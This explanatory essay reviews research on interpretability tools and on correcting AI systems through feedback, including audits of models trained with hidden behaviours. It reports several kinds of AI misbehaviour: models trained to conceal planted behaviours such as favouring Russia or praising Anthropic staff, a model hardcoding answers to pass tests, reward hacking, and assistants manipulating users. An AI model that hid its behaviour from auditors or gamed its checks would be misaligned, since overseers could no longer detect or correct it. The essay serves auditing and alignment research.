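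People can also check an explanation by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people guessed how a model would classify reviews, then edited the reviews to make it less confident, seeing its new output after each edit. None of the explanations helped them predict the model's answers, but some helped them lower its confidence, including lists of the weights that a simple model gave to words. Knowing which words mattered evidently helped people choose edits more than it helped them predict answers.

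In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023), thirteen people with some training in AI tried to diagnose faults in a simulated driving agent. Each fault was a change in behaviour after a particular event, such as entering a certain lane behind another car, and participants had to identify the event. Eight could request clips of the agent in situations they described, and five watched a fixed selection of its most important moments. For the first fault, all eight who could request clips found the right event by working through a list of four. For the second, they had to come up with the event themselves. Six of the eight revised their first guess, and four of those six improved it. Three of the five with fixed clips replaced a correct guess with one that was only partly right.

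Thirteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and all of them knew that the agent had a fault. The clips showed only the agent's behaviour, so these people found out what triggered the fault without an account of its reasoning.

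## Whether looking inside a model improves predictions of its behaviour

The people diagnosing the driving agent could only watch what it did. Researchers have also built tools that read a model's internals, hoping to learn what its behaviour and stated reasons do not show.

To test whether a tool for looking inside a model helps, researchers give an investigator, usually another AI model, transcripts of the studied model's responses to various inputs. A second investigator gets the same transcripts plus the tool's output. Each then predicts how the model will respond to new inputs, or tries to identify a behaviour that the researchers trained into it. The tool has helped if the second investigator does better. Both need the same transcripts because people who use a tool often also ask the model extra questions, and the answers alone may reveal the behaviour.

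Most of the tools read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input:

- Gradient attribution calculates how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Relevance patching is a refined version of it.
- The logit lens takes activations from partway through the model and converts them into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. The Jacobian lens also estimates how the remaining layers would change them.
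- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of features, which usually come with a label such as "AI regulation".
- An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text.
- Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another on the way to the output.
- Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honesty, to see how the model's replies change.

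Attribution and circuit tracing estimate what influences a model's output. Lenses, autoencoders and oracles mostly describe what its activations represent, information that may not affect what the model does next.

### Hidden decision rules

In *Pando*, the most tightly controlled of these studies, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, each with its own hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each input gave ten facts, such as the car's colour, price and horsepower, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them.

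A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third learned to give a false reason that cited facts their rule ignored, and the rest learned to give no reason. The investigator saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and, in most conditions, one other kind of evidence. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and a second AI model applied that rule to 90 more inputs to predict the original model's answers. The table gives the percentage of these predictions that were correct.

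| Shown with the ten answers | Models giving no reason | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

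Reading a model's stated reasons worked better than any tool when those reasons were true. When the model gave false reasons or none, the two forms of attribution added roughly 3 to 5 points. No other tool added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes made the investigator's predictions worse. Attribution helped most when evidence was limited, and relevance patching added about 10 points when the investigator had three answers to work from instead of ten.

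Attribution was much better at revealing which facts a rule used than how it used them. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the investigator's F-score for naming the right facts from 0.62 to 0.78. But on rules with four facts, which have 15 branching points that can each have their own cut-off, accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the other tools failed. Logit lens scores, for example, depended mainly on which fact was being scored and hardly at all on whether the rule used it, since a model has to register that a car is black whether or not colour affects its decision.

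Attribution's gain is harder to interpret because a simple program with no access to the models' internals did nearly as well as relevance patching. The program generated random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and combined their predictions by vote. Its accuracies in the three conditions were 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. It had an advantage, because it was written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. Still, its success shows that the investigator could have learned more from the ten answers, so attribution may partly have made up for what the investigator missed in them.

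The investigator also could not choose which inputs to give the model. Someone who could would change one fact at a time and see whether the answer changed, which is roughly what gradient attribution approximates. Part of the tool's value may therefore have been that it substituted for tests the investigator could not run.

### The most a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *D* be the answers the investigator has seen, *V* the model's stated reasons, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

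A(*D*, *V*, *W*) − A(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the new answer for someone who already has everything else. Its unit here is the nat. The result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats of information.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always guesses the more likely answer. The tool's output can raise or lower the probability of a "yes", and accuracy can improve by at most the average size of that shift. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far a given amount of information can shift a probability.

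For example, a tool that adds 0.01 nats can improve accuracy by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. A predictor comes very close to this limit if the transcript makes two answers equally likely and the tool always makes one of them 57% likely. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 57%, and the tool has added just under 0.01 nats.

A tool can also supply more information than another but improve accuracy less. If the transcript already makes "yes" 90% likely, and the tool moves this to 97% half the time and 83% the other half, it supplies about 0.03 nats of information. But the best guess is still "yes" every time, so accuracy doesn't change. The information could still help someone decide which answers to check by hand.

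The limit applies to a perfect predictor. Real investigators can gain more than the limit if a tool draws their attention to something they overlooked in the transcript, or gain nothing if they misread its output. So the gain of 3 to 5 points does not measure how much new information attribution supplied. The formula explains why a tool has little to add when a model's stated reasons are true and complete, since *V* then already contains the rule. Zhong and colleagues did not test this directly, because no investigator in their main comparison received both the stated reasons and a tool.

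### When an investigator can ask anything

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, let an investigator query 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke, with no limit on the number of queries. They planted a flaw in 24 of the models. In some, the predicted risk was too low for one group of patients. In others, it jumped abruptly at an arbitrary point, or was lower for patients with an established risk factor, as it had been for pneumonia patients with asthma.

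The investigator, GPT-6 Astra, could only invent patients and see what each model predicted for them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including 21 of the 24 runs with a reversed risk factor. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest reversal.

The investigator also reported many other problems, averaging 10 per run on flawed models and 17 on models with no planted flaw. Liu and Yang could check some of these reports, and 60% of those failed a test set in advance, though most of the failed reports described something real but small. The prompt had named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written for the same purpose found all 24, so the experiment doesn't show how well the investigator would find unexpected kinds of flaw.

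Liu and Yang also gave the investigator the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws. Its descriptions of them barely improved, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, up from 94.7%. Liu and Yang did not test whether weights would help it find flaws. On this evidence, asking unlimited questions makes up for most of what an investigator loses by not seeing inside a model, at least when the model takes only 25 inputs. A chatbot can receive any text, so an investigator has to know what to ask about.

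### Hidden behaviours in chatbots

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this harder problem in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to favour Russia's interests slightly in policy discussions, and another was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, so that an investigator could not find it just by asking.

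The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), could chat with the target and use one additional tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the target's internals. With that tool, another AI model wrote many different passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

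The five white-box tools helped with only a quarter of the models, raising success on those from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference with another quarter and lowered success by three to four points with the remaining half. The models they helped with had learned from documents and disclosed their behaviour most readily. Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% across all the models.

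Some effects were much larger than these averages. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of them, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder picked out features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools did slightly better than the oracle, with 15 successes each. None of the white-box tools helped with the models that praised Anthropic's staff. Having these models write the user's side of conversations did help, because they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

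### Good evidence and poor use of it

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

First, investigators may not use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of the text-completion tool, the investigator never tried it.

Second, a tool can distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort following up these reports. Black-box tools can also be distracting. When the investigator could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it questioned the model only about a third as often.

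Third, the investigator may not realise what the evidence means. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder highlighted features connected with the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

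A low score in AuditBench can reflect a weak investigator as well as a weak tool. The scores are a reasonable guide for an auditor choosing a tool today, who cares how the tool and investigator perform together. They are much weaker evidence about what the model's internals contain, because a more capable investigator might make better use of the same outputs from the tool.

### Biases in medical answers

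In another study of planted faults, the value of the tools depended on the fault. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, towards aggressive treatment for young patients, or towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator examined the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough, and an AI judge scored its description of each model's bias from 1 to 5.

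The Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder and steering towards honesty all helped the investigator find the racial bias. With one model, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. With the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In the worst example, the steered model mentioned a lithium prescription that was not in the patient's notes, and in one run the investigator used its whole budget on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. It did not test the patient's age in any run, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.

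Models with the racial bias mentioned it in their written reasoning for 79% of their biased answers, compared with only 9% for the age bias. So the tools helped with a fault that models usually disclosed anyway, and steering did harm with one they usually left out, which is the kind people most want to find by looking inside. However, three biases are too few to establish a pattern, and this investigator was not very thorough, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no tools.

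### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for odd behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Its system, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompts to find what causes it.

For example, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were called "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

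Karvonen and colleagues used experiments like this one to test whether the tools improve predictions. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, Opus reached an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions considerably worse. They also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3 8B. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

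The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt responsible, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

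In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the investigator concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The investigator had been closer to the right answer when it had only the transcript, in which the tool's default was the only visible source of the name.

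These results are consistent with Pando's. All three tools in CHIVE describe what activations represent, and tools of that kind gave almost no help in Pando. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution, the only kind of tool that helped in Pando. They also excluded steering and other interventions on the model, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result the investigator was supposed to predict. Their finding therefore counts against reading activations with current tools, but not against every way of looking inside a model.

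Anyone who can run a model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues treat these questions as stand-ins for ones that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Their result is discouraging for the harder questions, but a tool that failed to explain a coding mistake might still detect that a model had recognised a test.

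Defenders of the tools sometimes say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for people to test. Attribution did this when it drew attention to the copyright tags on the horse pictures. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published examples in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, each model put the right cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four examples are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions. Still, a tool deserves less credit for a discovery if someone reading the transcript would have thought of it anyway.

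### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know the right answer when they test the tools. But training a model to have one odd behaviour may leave traces that ordinary training does not, and these could make the tools look better than they are. For example, some researchers have trained models to keep a secret word. A tool can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active as the model begins its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misread the code, the cause was in the prompt, so looking for a concept missing from the conversation would not have found it. Karvonen and colleagues think this difference may be why their tools failed after succeeding in earlier studies.

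Planting a behaviour can also make the tools look worse by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues found that a sample of 80 of Pando's models scored only about 86% as high as the original model on chat quality. They then used a less damaging method to train new models to follow the same 80 rules. The logit lens tended to improve most where general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and it did not hold everywhere. Among the models with a bias about women, the Jacobian lens found less in those with the best chat quality.

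So results from planted behaviours can mislead in either direction, and nobody knows how closely these behaviours resemble the faults that future models will acquire in ordinary training. This uncertainty also affects the results for AuditBench's black-box tools. The best of these tools, which had models continue passages of text, worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

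Better tools might give better results. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving the investigator in Pando over about 25 hours, and it gained one or two points over relevance patching. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings for each of their tools, without success. Both were short attempts to improve existing methods, so they are weak evidence about what new kinds of tool could achieve. Zhong and colleagues recommend tools that follow a model's computation rather than just reading its state.

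### Checking for a known mechanism

Internal evidence has been more useful when researchers already knew what to look for. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of a language model's answers would be right after a distribution shift. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. A sound procedure checks the price against each limit. Earlier research had found internal values that correspond to the results of these two checks.

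Their best method works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a new question and record the internal values that stand for the intermediate result.
2. Copy those values into the model while it is working on other questions, which it is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether it now gives the same answer as it gave to the new question.

If it does, the answer to the new question probably came from the usual procedure and is more likely to be right. Otherwise, something else in the input probably influenced the answer.

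Huang and colleagues created a shift by making changes that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes made the model less accurate. They compared their method with earlier ones, such as using the model's confidence in its answer or training a classifier on internal values without knowing what those values do. Their method's average AUC was 13.84% higher.

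The argument for understanding depends on evidence like this, which helps show when a model has stopped using the procedure that made it reliable. But researchers first have to know the procedure and find it inside the model. They have done this for narrow tasks like comparing prices, but not for most of what a chatbot does, so they can't yet use the method to judge a general-purpose assistant.

### One method among several

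Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive model by itself and should be one of several imperfect methods used together. Combining methods is worthwhile only if they fail in different cases, a condition Butler and Finelli found very hard to verify for backup software.

AuditBench provides some evidence that methods differ in this way, although the clearest example involves two black-box methods. Some models deferred to users who were wrong. The investigator identified this in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 when it could also read Petri's summaries. With models that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37, apparently because it relied on them instead of exploring. An auditor would probably do better to have separate investigators use each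 method and combine their findings, so that false leads from one method do not distract an investigator who has good leads from another.

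## Correcting a system without knowing how it reasons

Reading a model's internals has so far done little to help people predict its behaviour, but people can correct a system they can't predict. When the mail sorter's user drags a message to the right folder, the program updates its count for every word in the message. The user doesn't choose which counts to change and may not know the program keeps any. People who think feedback on outputs is enough believe most correction works this way. The person only has to recognise a wrong answer, because the learning algorithm determines what to change.

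Feedback on outputs is most useful when few people could say how the system ought to reason. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that lays out computer chips. Engineers can train it by scoring each finished layout on measures such as power consumption and area. They would need detailed expertise in chip design to judge its individual decisions.

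### Choosing examples for an unknown learner

The number of examples a teacher needs to give depends partly on what they know about the learner. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, worked out how much a teacher loses by not knowing which rules the learner can form.

One simple learner places a threshold on a line. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the right answer is "yes" from 63 upwards. A teacher who knows that the learner uses a threshold needs to show it only two examples, 62 as a "no" and 63 as a "yes". If the examples come in random order, the learner can be sure of the threshold only after seeing both numbers, which takes about 67 examples on average.

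A teacher who doesn't know how the learner represents its inputs can't pick the two best examples in advance. For example, say each input is three numbers, and the learner answers "yes" when one of them is above a threshold, but the teacher doesn't know which one. The "yes" inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the "no" inputs are the same with minus signs. If the learner looks only at the first number and the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), the learner might set its threshold at 1.5, since the other "yes" inputs both start with 2, and get (1, 2, 3) wrong. Leaving out any other input could cause the same kind of error, depending on which number the learner looks at, so the teacher has to include all six. With 1,000 numbers per input, the teacher would need 2,000 examples, although two would be enough for any one of these learners. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that, in general,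 a teacher in this position can do no better than give random examples.

The teacher can do much better by testing the learner between examples, and doesn't need to work out which of the 1,000 numbers in each input the learner looks at. The teacher could give one "yes" and one "no", test the learner on all 2,000 inputs, use one of its mistakes as the next example, and repeat. The learner would get everything right after at most six examples, because the number it looks at takes only three values among the "yes" inputs and three among the "no" inputs.

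For the general case, Dasgupta and colleagues give a procedure that favours inputs the learner keeps getting wrong:

1. Give every input the same small weight and a random cut-off.
2. Test the learner on every input.
3. Double the weights of the inputs it got wrong, and repeat until those weights add up to at least 1.
4. When an input's weight passes its cut-off, give that input to the learner as an example.
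5. Test again, and stop when the learner makes no mistakes.

Suppose there are *m* inputs, the learner can form *N* different rules, and the best possible set of examples has *t* members. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the procedure succeeds within a limited number of rounds, and the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + *t* log₂ 2*m*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)).

For a threshold on a line with a million inputs and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to about 720 examples, far more than two but far fewer than a million. With only 100 inputs, the formula gives 124 examples, so it guarantees no saving over using all 100.

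The procedure often does well in practice. It selected 19 points from one artificial set of 4,000, and a classifier trained on those 19 was almost as accurate as one trained on the full set. It selected 4,445 images from a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

The theory assumes that the learner can represent the right rule and never again gets an example wrong once the teacher has given it, but a language model may repeat a mistake after a correction. The teacher also has to know the right answer to every input, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in the worst case the teacher must check every input. Testing the learner therefore reduces the number of examples it needs but not the amount of checking. The result supports the view that people can correct a system without understanding it, provided they can recognise a wrong answer wherever one might occur.

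*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) also found that a teacher can help a learner learn faster by quizzing it, even when the two represent inputs differently. Unlike Dasgupta's teacher, the teacher in this paper knows the learning algorithm.

### When naming a feature helps

A teacher can also correct a learner by naming the feature that matters. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, describes a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The learner then stops applying its rule for horses to anything that lives in water.

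Suppose the animals fall into *m* groups, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner then makes at most *m*² mistakes, however many features each animal has. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes. In a test on 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it had learned them all, even though a program picked the separating features at random.

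*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example of how much more a learner can gain from being told the deciding feature than from labels alone. Each input has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and one of them decides the label. If the learner gets only labels, an opponent who chooses the inputs can make it wrong every time, because infinitely many features will always fit the labels so far. If the teacher names the deciding feature after the first mistake, the learner makes no more mistakes.

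This contrast depends on there being infinitely many features. With a million features, a learner given only labels could follow the majority vote of the features that still fit. Each mistake would rule out at least half of those features, so the learner would make at most 19 mistakes. Naming the feature would still help, but it would prevent at most 18 of them.

Feature feedback can help more when the right rule combines several features. In Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), *Learning with feature feedback*, each document covers a mix of topics, some of which determine its label. Finding topic labels that fit the data is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It becomes easy if people also highlight words that led them to the document's label. The number of documents they need to mark then depends mostly on how many topics matter, and only weakly on the total number of topics.

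People seem to be good at this kind of highlighting. Five people labelled 50 newsgroup posts and picked out words in them. In four of the five newsgroups, the words they picked out predicted the label better than the words they passed over. The exception was a group for items on sale, which some of the labellers confused with the groups on cars and computer graphics.

But in simulations the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, and once there were plenty of labels, highlighting weakly predictive words was slightly harmful. This fits the message-sorting experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people who could only give labels ended up with the better sorter.

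The teacher's mistakes can also greatly increase the learner's. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a learner that would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher can be kept to (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes when the teacher's feedback is wrong *k* times. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, the limit rises from 10 to 65, and for some problems no method does much better. Errors do less harm when the learner gets only labels, since over a long run each wrong label adds little more than one mistake. Some kinds of feature feedback also avoid this worst case, and *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gives methods that tolerate an imperfect teacher without needing more feedback as the number of features grows.

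A teacher has to know about the task to name a feature, but someone can know that seahorses live in water without knowing anything about the learner. The seahorse example does involve a little of the learner's reasoning, because the teacher is responding to the learner's comparison of a seahorse with a horse, whereas the people highlighting words in newsgroup posts saw only the posts.

### Rewarding answers or steps

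Language models can write out their reasoning, so people can give them feedback on each step as well as on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths problems. They trained one model on those of its own solutions that reached the right number, and another to imitate complete solutions written by people.

| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
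|---|---|---|
| On answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The models got the answer right about equally often, although feedback on answers used at most four tokens per problem and the written solutions used hundreds. Feedback on steps produced better reasoning, but the figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if only one did.

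Some of the faults were minor. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. Its answer of 12 was correct, but its reasoning included the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to score solutions. One learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right, but its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspect that it found recognising a sound step easier than working out the answer. Using a reward model of this kind to train the model that had learned from answers cut the share of right answers with a faulty step from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same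 effect deliberately, improving a model's ability to check steps by rewarding it only for correctly judging whether the outcome is right.

Feedback on answers can improve reasoning, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other tasks. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users might learn to manipulate them, and the manipulation would raise its score.

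*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a larger advantage for feedback on steps when the problems were harder. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on these marks. When this model picked the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams, its pick had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different solutions, but feedback on steps also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about choosing good answers rather than learning to produce them.

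The people marking the steps needed to know mathematics, but not how the model worked. They judged whether each written step was correct, not whether it had influenced the answer.

### What DeepSeek did without step feedback

The strongest evidence that feedback on answers can be enough came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The researchers rewarded the model for right answers and for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but not for the content of its reasoning.

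The model tried each problem 16 times, and the training algorithm compared the attempts. It scored each one by

(reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards,

then made attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm applies that score to the whole attempt, so it doesn't know which step made the difference. Over many problems, though, useful steps turn up more often in right attempts, and the model learns to take them.

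R1-Zero's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek had avoided showing the model human solutions because it thought they might limit the model to human ways of reasoning.

The training had side effects that the reward did not penalise. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. In a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective. The researchers could see this fault in the text, so they corrected it without having to find its cause inside the model.

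DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning problems because a model in training can get high scores from them without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. The main trade-off in 2026 is still between reliable rewards and detailed ones. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for right answers as reliable when the check is trustworthy, but sparse, because they don't identify the useful steps. Rewards for steps give more detailed guidance, but they usually come from a model that can be wrong.

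Researchers are therefore trying to combine rewards for reasoning steps with rewards for correct answers. Reward models can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. To correct for this, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. A wrong solution with some good steps can then score higher than other wrong solutions, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from being well written.

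Checks on answers can also be wrong, even in programming, where checking seems easy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward by passing the tests used in training but failed a stricter set. About 48% of these programs were wrong, with a margin of error from 36% to 61%. The others included acceptable programs that the stricter tests had rejected by mistake.

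### Explaining what is wrong with an answer

Besides marking an answer wrong, a person can explain the error in the answer or in the system's reasoning. Suppose the sender version of the mail sorter files one of Bob's baseball messages under hockey. Anyone who knows baseball could explain the error in the answer by writing, "This is about baseball, because it describes an inning." But explaining the error in the reasoning, for example by writing, "You went by the sender's name, and you should ignore it," requires knowing which cue the sorter used.

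The mail sorter can't read either comment, but language models can learn from comments on their answers. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use messages that explain why an attempt failed, such as an error message from a program or a judge's comments. Their method has four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. It receives a message about what went wrong.
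3. With the message in view, the same model calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its attempt.
4. Training moves the original model towards these new probabilities, so that it learns to do better without the message.

If a program crashes because it reads past the end of a list, the error message might make the model much less likely to write the faulty line but barely change how likely it is to write the others. Training would then concentrate on that line, whereas DeepSeek's method would have given every line the same score. The person or program that supplies the message doesn't need to know which line was faulty or why the model wrote it.

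The method also outperformed standard training when the only feedback was whether each attempt was right. In that case, Hübotter and colleagues showed the model one of its successful attempts instead of a message about the failed one. A right answer can therefore help a model find its mistakes without anyone explaining them.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to write the improved answer on the first attempt. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on responses and the comments they received, without turning the comments into scores.

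Comments can make better use of an expert's time than scores alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert scores some of the model's responses and writes a long comment on each. The researchers use the scores and comments to update a reward model, which then supervises further training. Reward models trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust. This is evidence that comments help correct a model, but the expert could write them without understanding how the model had produced its responses.

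### When the answer is already right

Consistent with the argument for understanding, feedback on answers does little to correct a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Dasgupta and colleagues' teacher, for example, stops once the learner gets every available input right. In the example with three numbers, the learner would pass the final test while still looking at only one of them. If it looked at the first number and later received (1, −2, −3), it would answer "yes" regardless of the other two numbers.

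Rewards for right answers can also reinforce bad reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found faulty reasoning behind 20% to 40% of several language models' right answers. Training a model with rewards for right answers steadily raised its accuracy, but the share of right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at around 30%. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found a similar problem with questions about images. Training on answers alone made models more accurate, but they gave a right answer with consistent reasoning only 47.4% of the time, no more often than before. When the training also ranked the reasoning behind right answers, that figure reached 54.7%.

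Feedback on the written reasoning can reduce the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scored solutions against a list of criteria. The number of solutions that jumped to the right answer without a valid derivation fell from 175 to 50, but cases of steps irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118. This kind of feedback can correct only the reasoning a model writes down, which may not be what produced its answer.

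The alternative is to find or build examples on which good and bad reasoning give different answers. The mail sorter's user could copy every training message under each writer's name and keep the original labels. If the two folders held the same number of messages, each name would then appear equally often in both and would not help predict the folder. Ordinary label feedback would be enough to remove the shortcut, but the user would first have to suspect that names were the problem.

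Sometimes knowing the task is enough to build such examples. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) deals with models that pick the right option despite faulty reasoning. Adding options helps, because a guess is right 25% of the time with four options but 10% with ten. Wrong options that match common mistakes also help, because faulty reasoning then leads to a wrong answer, which training can penalise. An experienced teacher could write these options without seeing the model, but would be unlikely to anticipate a shortcut as strange as relying on a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph.

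In other cases, such as the asthma rule, people know which examples they need but can't ethically produce them.

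## Correcting a system through its explanations

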